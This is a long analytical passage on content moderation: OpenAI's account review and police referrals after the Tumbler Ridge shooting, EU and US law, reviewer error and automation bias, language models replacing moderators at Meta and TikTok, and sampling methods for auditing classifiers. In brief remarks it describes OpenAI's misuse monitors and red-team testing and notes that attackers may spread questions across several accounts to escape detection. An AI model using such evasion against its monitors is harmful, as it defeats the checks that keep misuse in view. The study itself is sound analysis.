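At OpenAI, specialists in biological threats help review accounts suspected of trying to create one. For violence, the company investigates cases more deeply when they show signs of serious real-world harm, and staff assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI describes these cases as a limited subset, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

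Each handover takes time, and specialists can catch only what the first reviewer passes on. If a general reviewer dismisses a coded threat as a joke, the expert who would have recognised it never sees it.

### Reviewing accounts instead of replies

In OpenAI's safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, real-time monitors rather than people clear individual replies. An account that reaches a defined risk threshold may get deeper automated review and then, "in certain cases", manual review. Signals of risk include repeated attempts to chain software exploits together or to get practical help with dangerous biology.

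OpenAI also applies a stricter setting to accounts it considers higher-risk, which makes the model refuse most of the dual-use cyber help it would normally give. This gives the company a milder option than a ban. A user on the stricter setting may never learn why the model has become less helpful.

People have a larger role in OpenAI's April 2026 description of its work against violence. In it, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations, with no mention of a machine tier between flagging and human review. Both descriptions may be accurate, since they cover different harms, but "flagged" may not mean the same thing in each.

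Some account penalties need no human reviewer. Business Standard reports that when software flags an attempt to get sexual material about children, ChatGPT removes the conversation and suspends the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and reports to the police.

Under OpenAI's threat model, slow human review can work for biological threats because an attacker would have to probe the model persistently over weeks or months. A ban two days after the first warning sign could still interrupt the attempt. A person planning a shooting may need far less help and time.

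Before OpenAI released the ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it tested this part of the system by sending two days of its red-teamers' traffic through the enforcement process. Every red-teamer active then ended up in the high-risk queue for human review, and staff reviewed and banned the accounts.

The test showed that the queue worked and that reviewers acted on the cases in it. It couldn't measure false bans, because everyone in it was behaving like an attacker, and a process that banned every user would also have passed. OpenAI didn't publish the number of accounts banned or how long the bans took. Red-teamers trying to break a product within a few days are also easier to notice than someone who spreads harmless-looking questions over several months and accounts. OpenAI lists using several accounts among the weaknesses it expects attackers to exploit.

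### When OpenAI tells the police

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), software sends a small team the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and the team can ban those users. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may refer it to law enforcement". At the time, it didn't refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. By April 2026, OpenAI was using firmer wording on violence, saying that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

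In February 2026, between those two statements, an 18-year-old whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had already banned killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. The company's abuse detection had identified the account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

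O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained how the company handled the account in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. After the automated flag, human reviewers had to decide whether the account broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police because it had found no "credible and imminent planning", which its threshold then required. OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account only after the police had released the attacker's name.

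This case was a success by the measures in the earlier sections, because software caught a dangerous account, people reviewed it and the company blocked it. The company failed afterwards, when it decided not to refer the case and when it tried to keep the banned user out. Neither failure affects recall or the automatic share.

Who made the decision is in dispute. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that people who were at the school filed 30 complaints against OpenAI in September. They allege that its investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part. He said that the investigators and the legal department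 report to him and together set and apply the standards for referrals.

OpenAI refused to show the conversations to the government of British Columbia, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. In late October, the company was also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). So the public still can't tell whether reviewers misjudged the account or correctly applied a threshold that was too high.

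OpenAI has since said that its criteria no longer depend on a user discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the June 2025 account today, it would make a referral. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

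O'Leary dated the looser criteria to "several months" before the letter of February 26, which would put them before the attack. OpenAI didn't give an exact date when asked, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If the new criteria were already in force, rechecking accounts banned under the old ones might have led to a referral in time. The letter doesn't mention any recheck. A company that changes a threshold after a mistake has good reason to apply the new one to old cases too, at least for the most serious harms.

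Looser criteria should produce more referrals to law enforcement, and some will be wrong. OpenAI made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no earlier total for comparison and didn't say how many led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing particular figures.

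One case that OpenAI cited shows how seriously a referral can affect the person reported. A Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody, accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the child. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is true, but if it is false, the referral did far more harm than wrongly deleting a post would. A weight of 10 for a false block would therefore be much too low for a false referral.

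### Where the law asks for a person

Article 20(6) of the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints. A platform could argue that this lets software draft every answer as long as qualified people oversee the process, while a user might expect a person to read each complaint. The duty applies to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, so it probably doesn't cover a private conversation with a chatbot. Most small companies are exempt.

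Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Closing an account that someone needs to earn a living may well qualify, but deleting one comment rarely will. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented or if the law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

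A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a person is involved late in the process. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a classifier's score that reviewers almost always follow, although the court was ruling on credit.

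In the EU, Article 18 of the DSA requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The United States has no comparable general duty for AI companies, so OpenAI could set its own threshold for reporting threats. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argued in Bond's report that the underlying problem is relying on companies to regulate themselves.

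US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, though they don't have to search for it. These reports far outnumber police referrals for violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026.

The police may need a warrant to open a reported file if no employee has looked at it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to images that its employees had earlier classified as child sexual abuse. Google reported the attachments without an employee opening them, and an investigator then opened them without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states held that this was an unlawful search. The police may repeat a private company's search without a warrant, but they may not go beyond it, as the investigator did by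 viewing files that no one at Google had opened. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had accepted warrantless viewing after a hash match, so whether the police need a warrant depends partly on where the case arises.

Investigators can act faster if a company employee views each file before the company reports it. At two minutes per report, the reports OpenAI files in half a year would keep about four reviewers busy every day. The staffing cost is small for a company of that size, but the reviewers would spend their working days looking at abuse.

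### What the reviewer has to see

A human check is a formality if the reviewer gets only a score, an excerpt and a button marked "confirm". In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a similar case, in which drivers challenged Uber's closure of their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

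The reviewer needs the whole item, in a language they read well, along with the rule it may have broken and the reason it was flagged. For a threat, they also need what came before it and the account's history. In a chatbot case, that includes the model's replies, because a violent sentence can be the user's own idea or a response to a story the model was writing. The reviewer must also have the authority to overrule the software without giving more justification than they would for agreeing with it.

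Hiding the classifier's score until the reviewer has made a first judgement may help, because someone who has just read "97% likely to be harmful" will probably look for evidence of harm. The score is still useful afterwards, since a disagreement between the reviewer and the classifier is a good reason for a second opinion.

Privacy limits what reviewers can see. OpenAI restricts its reviewers' access to user information and makes them work in secure systems. It has also promised some customers not to retain their data, which may leave little to review. A company that wants careful human review has to keep more of its users' conversations, and many users would object.

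Reviewers' time is the other limit. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer with two minutes can read 500 words, more than enough for a comment. A user's conversations with a chatbot can easily run to 20,000 words, which take 80 minutes to read. If 1% of the 12,000 daily cases in the staffing example were that long and reviewers read them in full, the service would need 93 reviewers on duty instead of 67.

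## How well reviewers judge, and the language models replacing them

The staffing example in the last section assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, and the cost rule used an invented error rate of 10%. No single measured rate could replace that figure, because how often reviewers err depends on which cases they get, how many of those are harmful and whether they have already seen the software's verdict.

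### How often reviewers agree

Most moderation cases have no answer key, so researchers usually check whether two people independently reach the same verdict. The plain percentage of matching verdicts is misleading when harm is rare. If two reviewers each flagged 2.7% of posts at random, they would still agree on about 95% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

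Kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two researchers independently judged the text and images of Bluesky posts for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) and reached a kappa of 0.813, which is high. In their random sample, 2.7% of posts were harmful. If kappa were the same for that sample alone, the two would agree on 99% of the posts, but when one judged a post harmful, the other would agree only 82% of the time.

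Professional moderators probably agree less than the two researchers did, who could presumably take their time. Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and may make thousands in a shift (Spence and DeMarco, 2025, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*).

Taking the majority verdict of several reviewers removes some mistakes. If each of three reviewers is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 97% of the time. Voting doesn't help with mistakes that the reviewers share. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared pools of reviewers by how well their decisions protected different groups from posts those groups perceive as toxic. With a single reviewer from a pool matched to Reddit's users, women were 4.5 points less protected than with one from the general population. With a majority vote of 20 reviewers, the gap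 was still 4.7 points. Removing a post whenever any of five reviewers flagged it widened the gap to 10.7 points, while men were 3.7 points better protected than with the general pool.

### Why hard cases make reviewers look worse

A reviewer who gets only the cases that software couldn't settle will make mistakes more often than an equally good reviewer who gets an average sample. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 cases are easy and 1,000 are hard, and that reviewers get 2% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones wrong. The error rate is then 3.8% for a reviewer who gets an average sample and 20% for one who gets only the hard cases.

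| Cases left to reviewers | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 380 | 3.8% |
| 4,000 easy and 1,000 hard | 280 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 hard | 200 | 20% |

There is some evidence that the cases models leave undecided are also hard for people. In the experiment by Jung and colleagues described earlier, human judges agreed with each other less often on those cases.

This can make a model look better than it is. If it handled the 9,000 easy cases and got 3% of them wrong, its error rate would be far below the reviewers' 20%, even though reviewers would have got only 2% of those same cases wrong. A fair comparison has to test the model and the reviewers on the same items.

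### When there is little to find

People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which observers missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, collected 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. In their account of the earlier research, when targets are rare, observers mainly demand more evidence before reporting one, rather than losing sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from everything else. This should also reduce false alarms. Suppose a reviewer who misses 7% of harmful items wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On the standard model of such decisions, a reviewer with the same sensitivity who misses 30% would wrongly flag about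 0.5%. In a queue of 10,000 items with 100 harmful ones, misses would rise from 7 to 30 and false alarms would fall from 495 to about 47. Total mistakes would drop from 502 to about 77, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would see a large improvement.

These experiments mostly used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters. Radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices, so professional moderators may too. But judging a post is often closer to sorting than to searching, and in sorting tasks the opposite can happen. As a category becomes rare, people who don't learn whether they were right can start to include items they would once have left out. A moderator who seldom hears how a case ended could therefore begin to block too much.

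Part of the problem may be boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and traced most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. One possible remedy is to mix in short runs in which targets are frequent and tell people how they did. In earlier experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, this made observers more willing to report a target even after targets became rare again. A service could do the same with posts whose correct verdict it already knows.

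The rarity of harmful items is a bigger problem in the random samples that companies label to estimate prevalence than in the review band, where such items are fairly common. On Instagram, Meta's estimate for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and a changed workflow. It is unclear from this whether reviewers had been missing rare violations or reading the rule more narrowly, but the change in labelling apparently raised the estimate by about half.

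### Deferring to the software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they thought well of AI. Much of a moderator's work also consists of accepting or changing proposed labels, though the participants weren't moderators. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research that found the same bias in moderation, where reviewers' verdicts came to match the software's closely.

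Suppose the software misses 20% of the harmful posts in a queue, a reviewer working alone misses 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the reviewer adopts the software's verdict in half of the cases, the reviewer's misses rise to 15%, and the two agree on 87% of the harmful posts instead of 74%. Agreement rises only because the reviewer has stopped checking half of the posts, but a company might take it as proof that its software is reliable. A simple precaution suggested by the experiment is to make rejecting a suggestion as quick as accepting it.

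### What the work does to reviewers

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. On a standard questionnaire, 24% reported moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. An earlier online survey found moderate to severe distress in 35% of moderators, but moderators harmed by the job may have been more likely to answer it. This is less of a concern in the newer survey because 80% of the moderators took part.

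More than a quarter of the moderators saw content they found distressing every day. Those who saw it daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than colleagues who saw it weekly or monthly, and had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from witnessing other people's suffering. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't establish that the exposure caused the distress. Moderators who were already unwell may have found more of the material upsetting. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

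Counselling and similar services seem to help only partly. Moderators who used them had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but Spence and DeMarco found no significant difference in general distress.

Exposure may affect moderators' judgement as well as their health. People tend to find a false claim more believable after seeing it several times, and moderators who check misinformation see the same claims repeatedly. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* found that encouraging working moderators to think about accuracy protected them from this effect.

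AI companies expose their own staff to similar material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares moderators with red-teamers, who have to get a model to produce disturbing content, document it and then start again.

### People and models on the same videos

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six language models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The videos were in a dozen languages and covered three topics that some advertisers avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each video without special training for the task. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

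| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

People scored well above the models on F1. Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly more of the risky videos than people did, but it raised too many false alarms. GPT-4o missed too many risky videos, catching only 64% of those about death, injury and conflict, compared with 96% for people.

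The test favoured the human reviewers, because reviewers at the company had also produced the labels used to score the models. A senior colleague checked a sample of the reviewers' decisions, and the human score reflects how often that colleague upheld them. The models had to match the labels that resulted from this process. If a rule was open to interpretation, a model's answer counted as wrong when it differed from the label, but a reviewer's counted as wrong only when the senior colleague objected.

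All four researchers worked for Zefr, a brand safety company. Such companies keep advertisements away from unsuitable videos, usually by combining human review with machine learning. The researchers concluded that people are more accurate, models are much cheaper and a combination is promising, which suits a company in that business. That isn't a reason to dismiss the results, especially as Zefr published the dataset, but an outside replication would be stronger evidence.

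More than half of the videos were risky, so the precision figures don't apply to an ordinary feed. The scores imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged about 23% of the safe videos and people flagged about 2%. If those rates held in a feed where only 1% of videos were risky, precision would be about 4% for the model and 29% for people. Most safe videos in a real feed are probably easier to recognise than those in the test, so both would do better than this. Still, a fairly small gap in F1 can hide a large difference in how often safe videos are wrongly flagged.

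Some of the models' mistakes were crude. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with one about a lawn-care company called a "grass dealer". The models generally did worse on languages other than English. People also made mistakes, including one reviewer who failed to recognise a fictional serial killer whom all the models identified.

### Newer comparisons

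The models in the Zefr study date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a newer system that uses a language model to label samples of content. On test sets labelled by policy experts, its F1 score was within about 0.5% of the human reviewers' and its accuracy within about 3.2%. Both the reviewers and the model were scored against the experts' labels, so the gap may be smaller than in the Zefr study because of fairer scoring as well as better technology. A company ran these tests internally, using a prompt its staff had tuned for the task.

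Hate speech remains harder. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that in every language it examined, full automation would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss a substantial share of the hate speech. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Much of the difficulty came from tweets that were rude or aggressive but didn't attack a protected group. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% were of this kind.

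The supervised models in that study were better at ranking tweets than at deciding whether each one was hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, so a reviewer who read only those would find hateful tweets about 16 times as often as in a random sample. The other half were scattered among the remaining 96.8%, which would be impractical for people to search.

Models also have trouble with reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested several moderation models on such language in November 2026. WildGuard almost never recognised a reclaimed use and classified only 37% of the texts correctly. Systems that could identify reclaimed uses reasonably well still tended to treat them as hateful or toxic. A model therefore has to both identify what the speaker meant and apply a rule that takes that meaning into account.

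### What a platform gains from replacing reviewers

A model doesn't get tired, and it usually gives the same answer to the same post. When a rule changes, a company can give the model the new wording at once instead of retraining thousands of people. But a model that misapplies a rule gets every similar case on the platform wrong, whereas a reviewer's misunderstanding affects only the cases that reviewer handles. Engineers can correct the model's mistake everywhere at once if somebody notices it.

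Language coverage is another strong argument for language models. Meta (2026) announced in March that its new systems would work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. It had previously covered about 80 languages. Covering a language doesn't guarantee accuracy in it, but even a mediocre model may be an improvement where a platform has no reviewers for that language.

Models can also combine signals that might look innocent to a person who saw each one separately. Meta gives the example of a login from a new location, followed by a new password and edits to the profile. In early tests, Meta's systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Companies tend to pick their successes when they announce a new system, so these results show what the models can do well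 but not how they perform on average.

The strongest moral argument for replacing reviewers with language models is that fewer people would have to look at abuse and gore all day. Meta says it wants to hand over repetitive reviews of graphic content. Whether the remaining reviewers benefit depends on how the company divides the work. If it cut its review staff by half and their graphic cases by only a third, each remaining reviewer would see a third more graphic cases than before.

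### Meta's shift to language models

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (December 2025) reported that large language models were better than both the company's existing software and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. It described a transition "over the next few years". Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) added that the company would rely less on the outside firms that employ many of its reviewers. People would still make the most consequential decisions, including those on final appeals against account closures and reports to the police. Meta promised to put AI first only where it had consistently outperformed the existing systems in all tests.

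Language models have taken over about half of the review requests that Meta once sent to people, and the company plans to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to press summaries of a Financial Times report. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the takeover of that half to 2025. Ekonomichna Pravda's Ukrainian summary, *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, gives the date as "this year", which would be 2026. The later date fits better with Meta's own reports, since the company wrote in March 2026 that it was only beginning to deploy the new systems.

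The 50% is a share of review requests, so it doesn't mean that Meta halved its staff or that people used to decide everything else. Giving reviewers' cases to a language model raises the automatic share, even if the model decides every case as they would have. In the staffing example, the share would rise from 88.9% to 94.4% if a model took half of the reviewers' cases, and to 98.9% if it took 90%.

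### Thirteen percent fewer errors

Meta says that in tests since March its language models have, on average, made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. These percentages are relative, so if reviewers got 100 of 1,000 test cases wrong, for example, the models got 87 wrong. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the published accounts don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included. Meta does say it compares AI decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so an "error" may often mean a disagreement with them.

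In November, however, several employees told The Guardian anonymously that automated systems misread context, especially outside English, and often delete harmless posts. They also said that some moderation teams had shrunk to half or a third of their former size, and that users had a much harder time reaching anyone who could reverse a decision. An insider quoted by The Decoder complained that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout and that models also limited the reach of harmless posts without removing them.

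Both accounts could be true. Suppose that 80% of Meta's test cases were in English and that reviewers were equally accurate in every language. If the models made 25% fewer errors in English and 35% more in other languages, they would make 13% fewer errors overall. The total also depends on how many cases are decided. If the models make 13% fewer errors per case but decide 15% more cases, the total number of errors would be about the same as before.

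The employees see cases that never appear in a public report, but they can't say how common the failures are, and people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs have reason to judge the replacement harshly. Meta's published precision figures give their criticism little support. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, precision went from more than 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to around 92% at the end of the first half of 2026 on Instagram, and from more than 90% to around 91% on Facebook. These are Meta's own estimates for all removed content, whether people or software removed it. They don't cover posts that Meta showed to fewer people instead of removing, and precision could have declined in smaller languages without it showing in these figures.

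### Counting takedowns from outside

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025. In the first six months of 2026 it recorded 514, according to Infobae. The monthly average rose almost fivefold, from about 18 to 86. Some news reports compared the 2025 figure with 657 incidents in the first half of 2026, but that total covers all platforms.

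The count shows that more people are reporting such cases and that the group can document them, but not how many of the decisions were wrong or whether AI made them. The group may have become better known, which would bring in more reports even if Meta's behaviour didn't change. A few hundred cases are also too few to indicate the error rate on services with billions of posts.

Of 296 cases with a known user appeal, 98 had a documented answer, and it isn't clear how many of those answers came from a person. This fits the employees' complaint about unreachable staff, although some users may have received an answer that the group never saw.

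Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, could in principle establish how many accounts Meta wrongly closed, but Meta rarely supplies the material needed for a review. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* reports that Meta did so in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible complaints about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre sided with the user in about a third of the few account cases it could examine, but those cases aren't a random sample, so a third isn't Meta's error rate.

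### TikTok's smaller workforce

Social Media Today reports that the number of TikTok's EU moderators fell from 6,354 to 3,738, a drop of 41%. The small rise in the first half of 2026 suggests that the steep decline may have ended for now.

A headcount doesn't show how many hours moderators work, which languages they cover or how many posts they see. Roughly 6.1 million of TikTok's EU removals in that half-year weren't fully automatic, which is around 13 per moderator per working day. Someone deciding a case every 30 seconds would produce far more, so TikTok's moderators must spend most of their time on other work, such as reviewing posts they leave up, handling appeals and checking the software. Cutting staff could weaken all of this work without visibly changing the number of removals.

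### When the model's teachers leave

Meta trained its language models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder. The models can still outperform those reviewers. If people are right 90% of the time and their errors are random, a model that has learned the verdict most of them would give can be right more often than any one of them, just as a majority vote can. But the model also learns the mistakes that most of them make, so if reviewers routinely mistook a dialect for aggression, it will too.

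New kinds of harm are harder to judge. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that language models judge by a distorted image of past language, so moderation will still need people who know how a community speaks now. Meta says its new systems adapt to changing slang, code words and emoji. They may well do so faster than a reviewer whose training manual is a year old, but someone who understands the new meaning still has to confirm that the model has got it right.

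Without such people, a company could let the model label new cases and train its successor on the results. Suppose a new coded threat appears in 1,000 posts and the model releases 900 of them. The successor is trained on data that labels nine in ten such posts harmless. If the company also builds its test set from the model's labels, the 900 releases count as correct, and measured accuracy stays high even as more harm is missed.

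Measurements of harm can fail in the same way. Meta said in March 2026 that it had begun using AI to help estimate prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models closing gaps in enforcement. Meta may be right, but if similar models both remove posts and label the sample, a violating post that they misclassify stays on the platform and is also left out of the prevalence estimate.

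The usual safeguard is a set of cases labelled by experts, called a gold set. In the system described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, the language model must meet a minimum standard on a gold set before the company uses the model's figures. The company then repeats the test on fresh sets to catch changes in the content, the rules or the model. Labelling these sets takes far fewer people than reviewing every case, but those people need to know the rules well and keep up with how users speak.

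The market for such work is moving towards specialists. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), more than 1,000 annotators in Kenya lost their jobs when Meta ended a large contract in February 2026, while advertisements for annotators with PhDs have become fairly common. A doctorate helps an annotator check a model's chemistry, but it is little help in recognising new insults used in Nairobi.

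## How automatic decisions are checked by sampling and appeals

A company has to check its software's decisions on real traffic, including items the software released, to learn how much harm the live system lets through, because a gold set only shows how well a model handles cases that experts have picked. It can draw random samples of these decisions or study the ones that users appeal.

### What flagged items can't reveal

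Suppose the image generator's owner reviews only the outputs that the classifier flagged in the million-output month. The staff look at 1,900 outputs and find 1,600 harmful ones, of which the classifier had blocked 1,350. They would calculate its recall as 84.4%. The true figure is 67.5%, because the classifier failed to flag another 400 harmful outputs. If it had missed 4,000 instead, its recall would be 24%, but the staff would still calculate 84.4%.

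Medical researchers call this verification bias. The paper *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles the diagnosis, only to men whose result is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they have little information about how many men below the threshold have cancer. Statistical corrections exist but, as the title suggests, they work badly when there are few false negatives, and a moderation audit may find only a handful.

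According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the positive results makes sensitivity (the medical term for recall) look too high and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test clears) look too low. The second effect is even larger for the image generator. The staff see 300 harmless outputs, of which the classifier blocked 150, so it appears to block half of all harmless outputs when it actually blocks 150 out of 998,000.

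Checking negative results with a weaker test doesn't solve the problem, because both measures come out too high when doctors use a better test to confirm positive results. A company may make the same mistake if specialists check the content it blocks and a cheap model checks the content it lets through.

### A random sample of the released outputs

Auditors can check automatic decisions by labeling random samples of both the blocked and the released outputs. The error rate among blocked outputs is easy to estimate. If auditors label 300 of the 1,500 automatic blocks and find 30 mistakes, they can estimate that the classifier's precision is between about 86% and 93%.

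The released outputs are much harder because so few are harmful. The classifier left 998,100 outputs unflagged, and 400 of them were harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would be expected to contain about four. Finding four gives an estimate of about 400 missed outputs, but the luck of the draw could easily have produced two or seven. The 95% interval runs from roughly 110 to 1,020. The classifier's recall is

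recall = 1,350 / (1,350 + 250 + missed outputs)

where the 250 are the harmful outputs that reviewers caught. It could therefore lie anywhere from about 51% to 79%. With a sample of only 1,000, the auditors would find nothing harmful two times out of three, and the company might conclude that nothing had got through.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many labels it takes to estimate a rare rate p to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence:

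labels = (1 − p) / p × (1.96 / 0.2)²

If 1 in 100 released items is harmful, reviewers would need to label about 9,500 items to estimate that rate to within 20% of its value. They would need to label about 96,000 at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 240,000 at the image generator's rate of 4 in 10,000. At two minutes each, 240,000 labels would take 8,000 hours. Halving the margin to 10% would require four times as many labels.

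### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Most released outputs are obviously harmless, so a purely random sample spends nearly all its labels on them. Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups, usually by classifier score, and samples some groups more heavily than others. Suppose that 20,000 of the unflagged outputs scored just below the review band and that these include 300 of the 400 missed ones. The auditors could spend 2,000 of their 10,000 labels on this group and 8,000 on the rest, in addition to the 300 for blocked outputs. A typical result would be:

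| Group | Outputs | Labelled | Found harmful | Outputs each find stands for | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the classifier | 1,500 | 300 | 270 | 5 | 1,350 |
| Just below the review band | 20,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| All other unflagged outputs | 978,100 | 8,000 | 1 | 122 | 122 |

The classifier blocked an estimated 1,350 of 2,022 harmful outputs, a recall of 67%. The auditors calculated this by multiplying each harmful output they found by the number of outputs it represented in full traffic, and adding the 250 that reviewers caught. Without weighting, recall would be 90% (270 of the 301 they found), which is too high because they sampled blocked outputs far more heavily than the others.

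The 95% interval for missed outputs is now about 270 to 1,000, which puts recall between 52% and 72%. Nearly all of the improvement is at the upper end. The auditors can estimate fairly well how many misses scored just below the band, but their estimate for the other 978,100 outputs depends on a single miss they found, and finding one more would have added 122 to the total.

If the auditors used all 10,000 labels near the threshold, where they made almost all their finds, they would overestimate recall, because the sample would leave out every harmful output that the classifier scored as clearly safe. They would expect to find 150 harmful outputs and would calculate a recall of 70% to 72%. This interval is much narrower, but it doesn't contain the true value of 67.5%.

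Classifiers can miss unsafe posts whose scores are not close to any threshold. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* identified the most similar unlabelled post for each of 336 image posts that Bluesky's software had labelled. The researchers ran the unlabelled posts through the public version of Bluesky's rules, reviewed the 289 that the rules still didn't flag and judged 36 of them unsafe. Of those 36, 22 had scored fairly close to a threshold. The other 14 hadn't, because the classifier had detected their content only in categories that no rule used. An audit limited to scores near the thresholds would have missed all 14.

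A good design samples every group, but unevenly. Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample in each group, then labelling more items in the groups where results vary most. On comments from six Reddit communities, this method needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling for the same margin of error. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias its estimates, since people still judge every sampled item.

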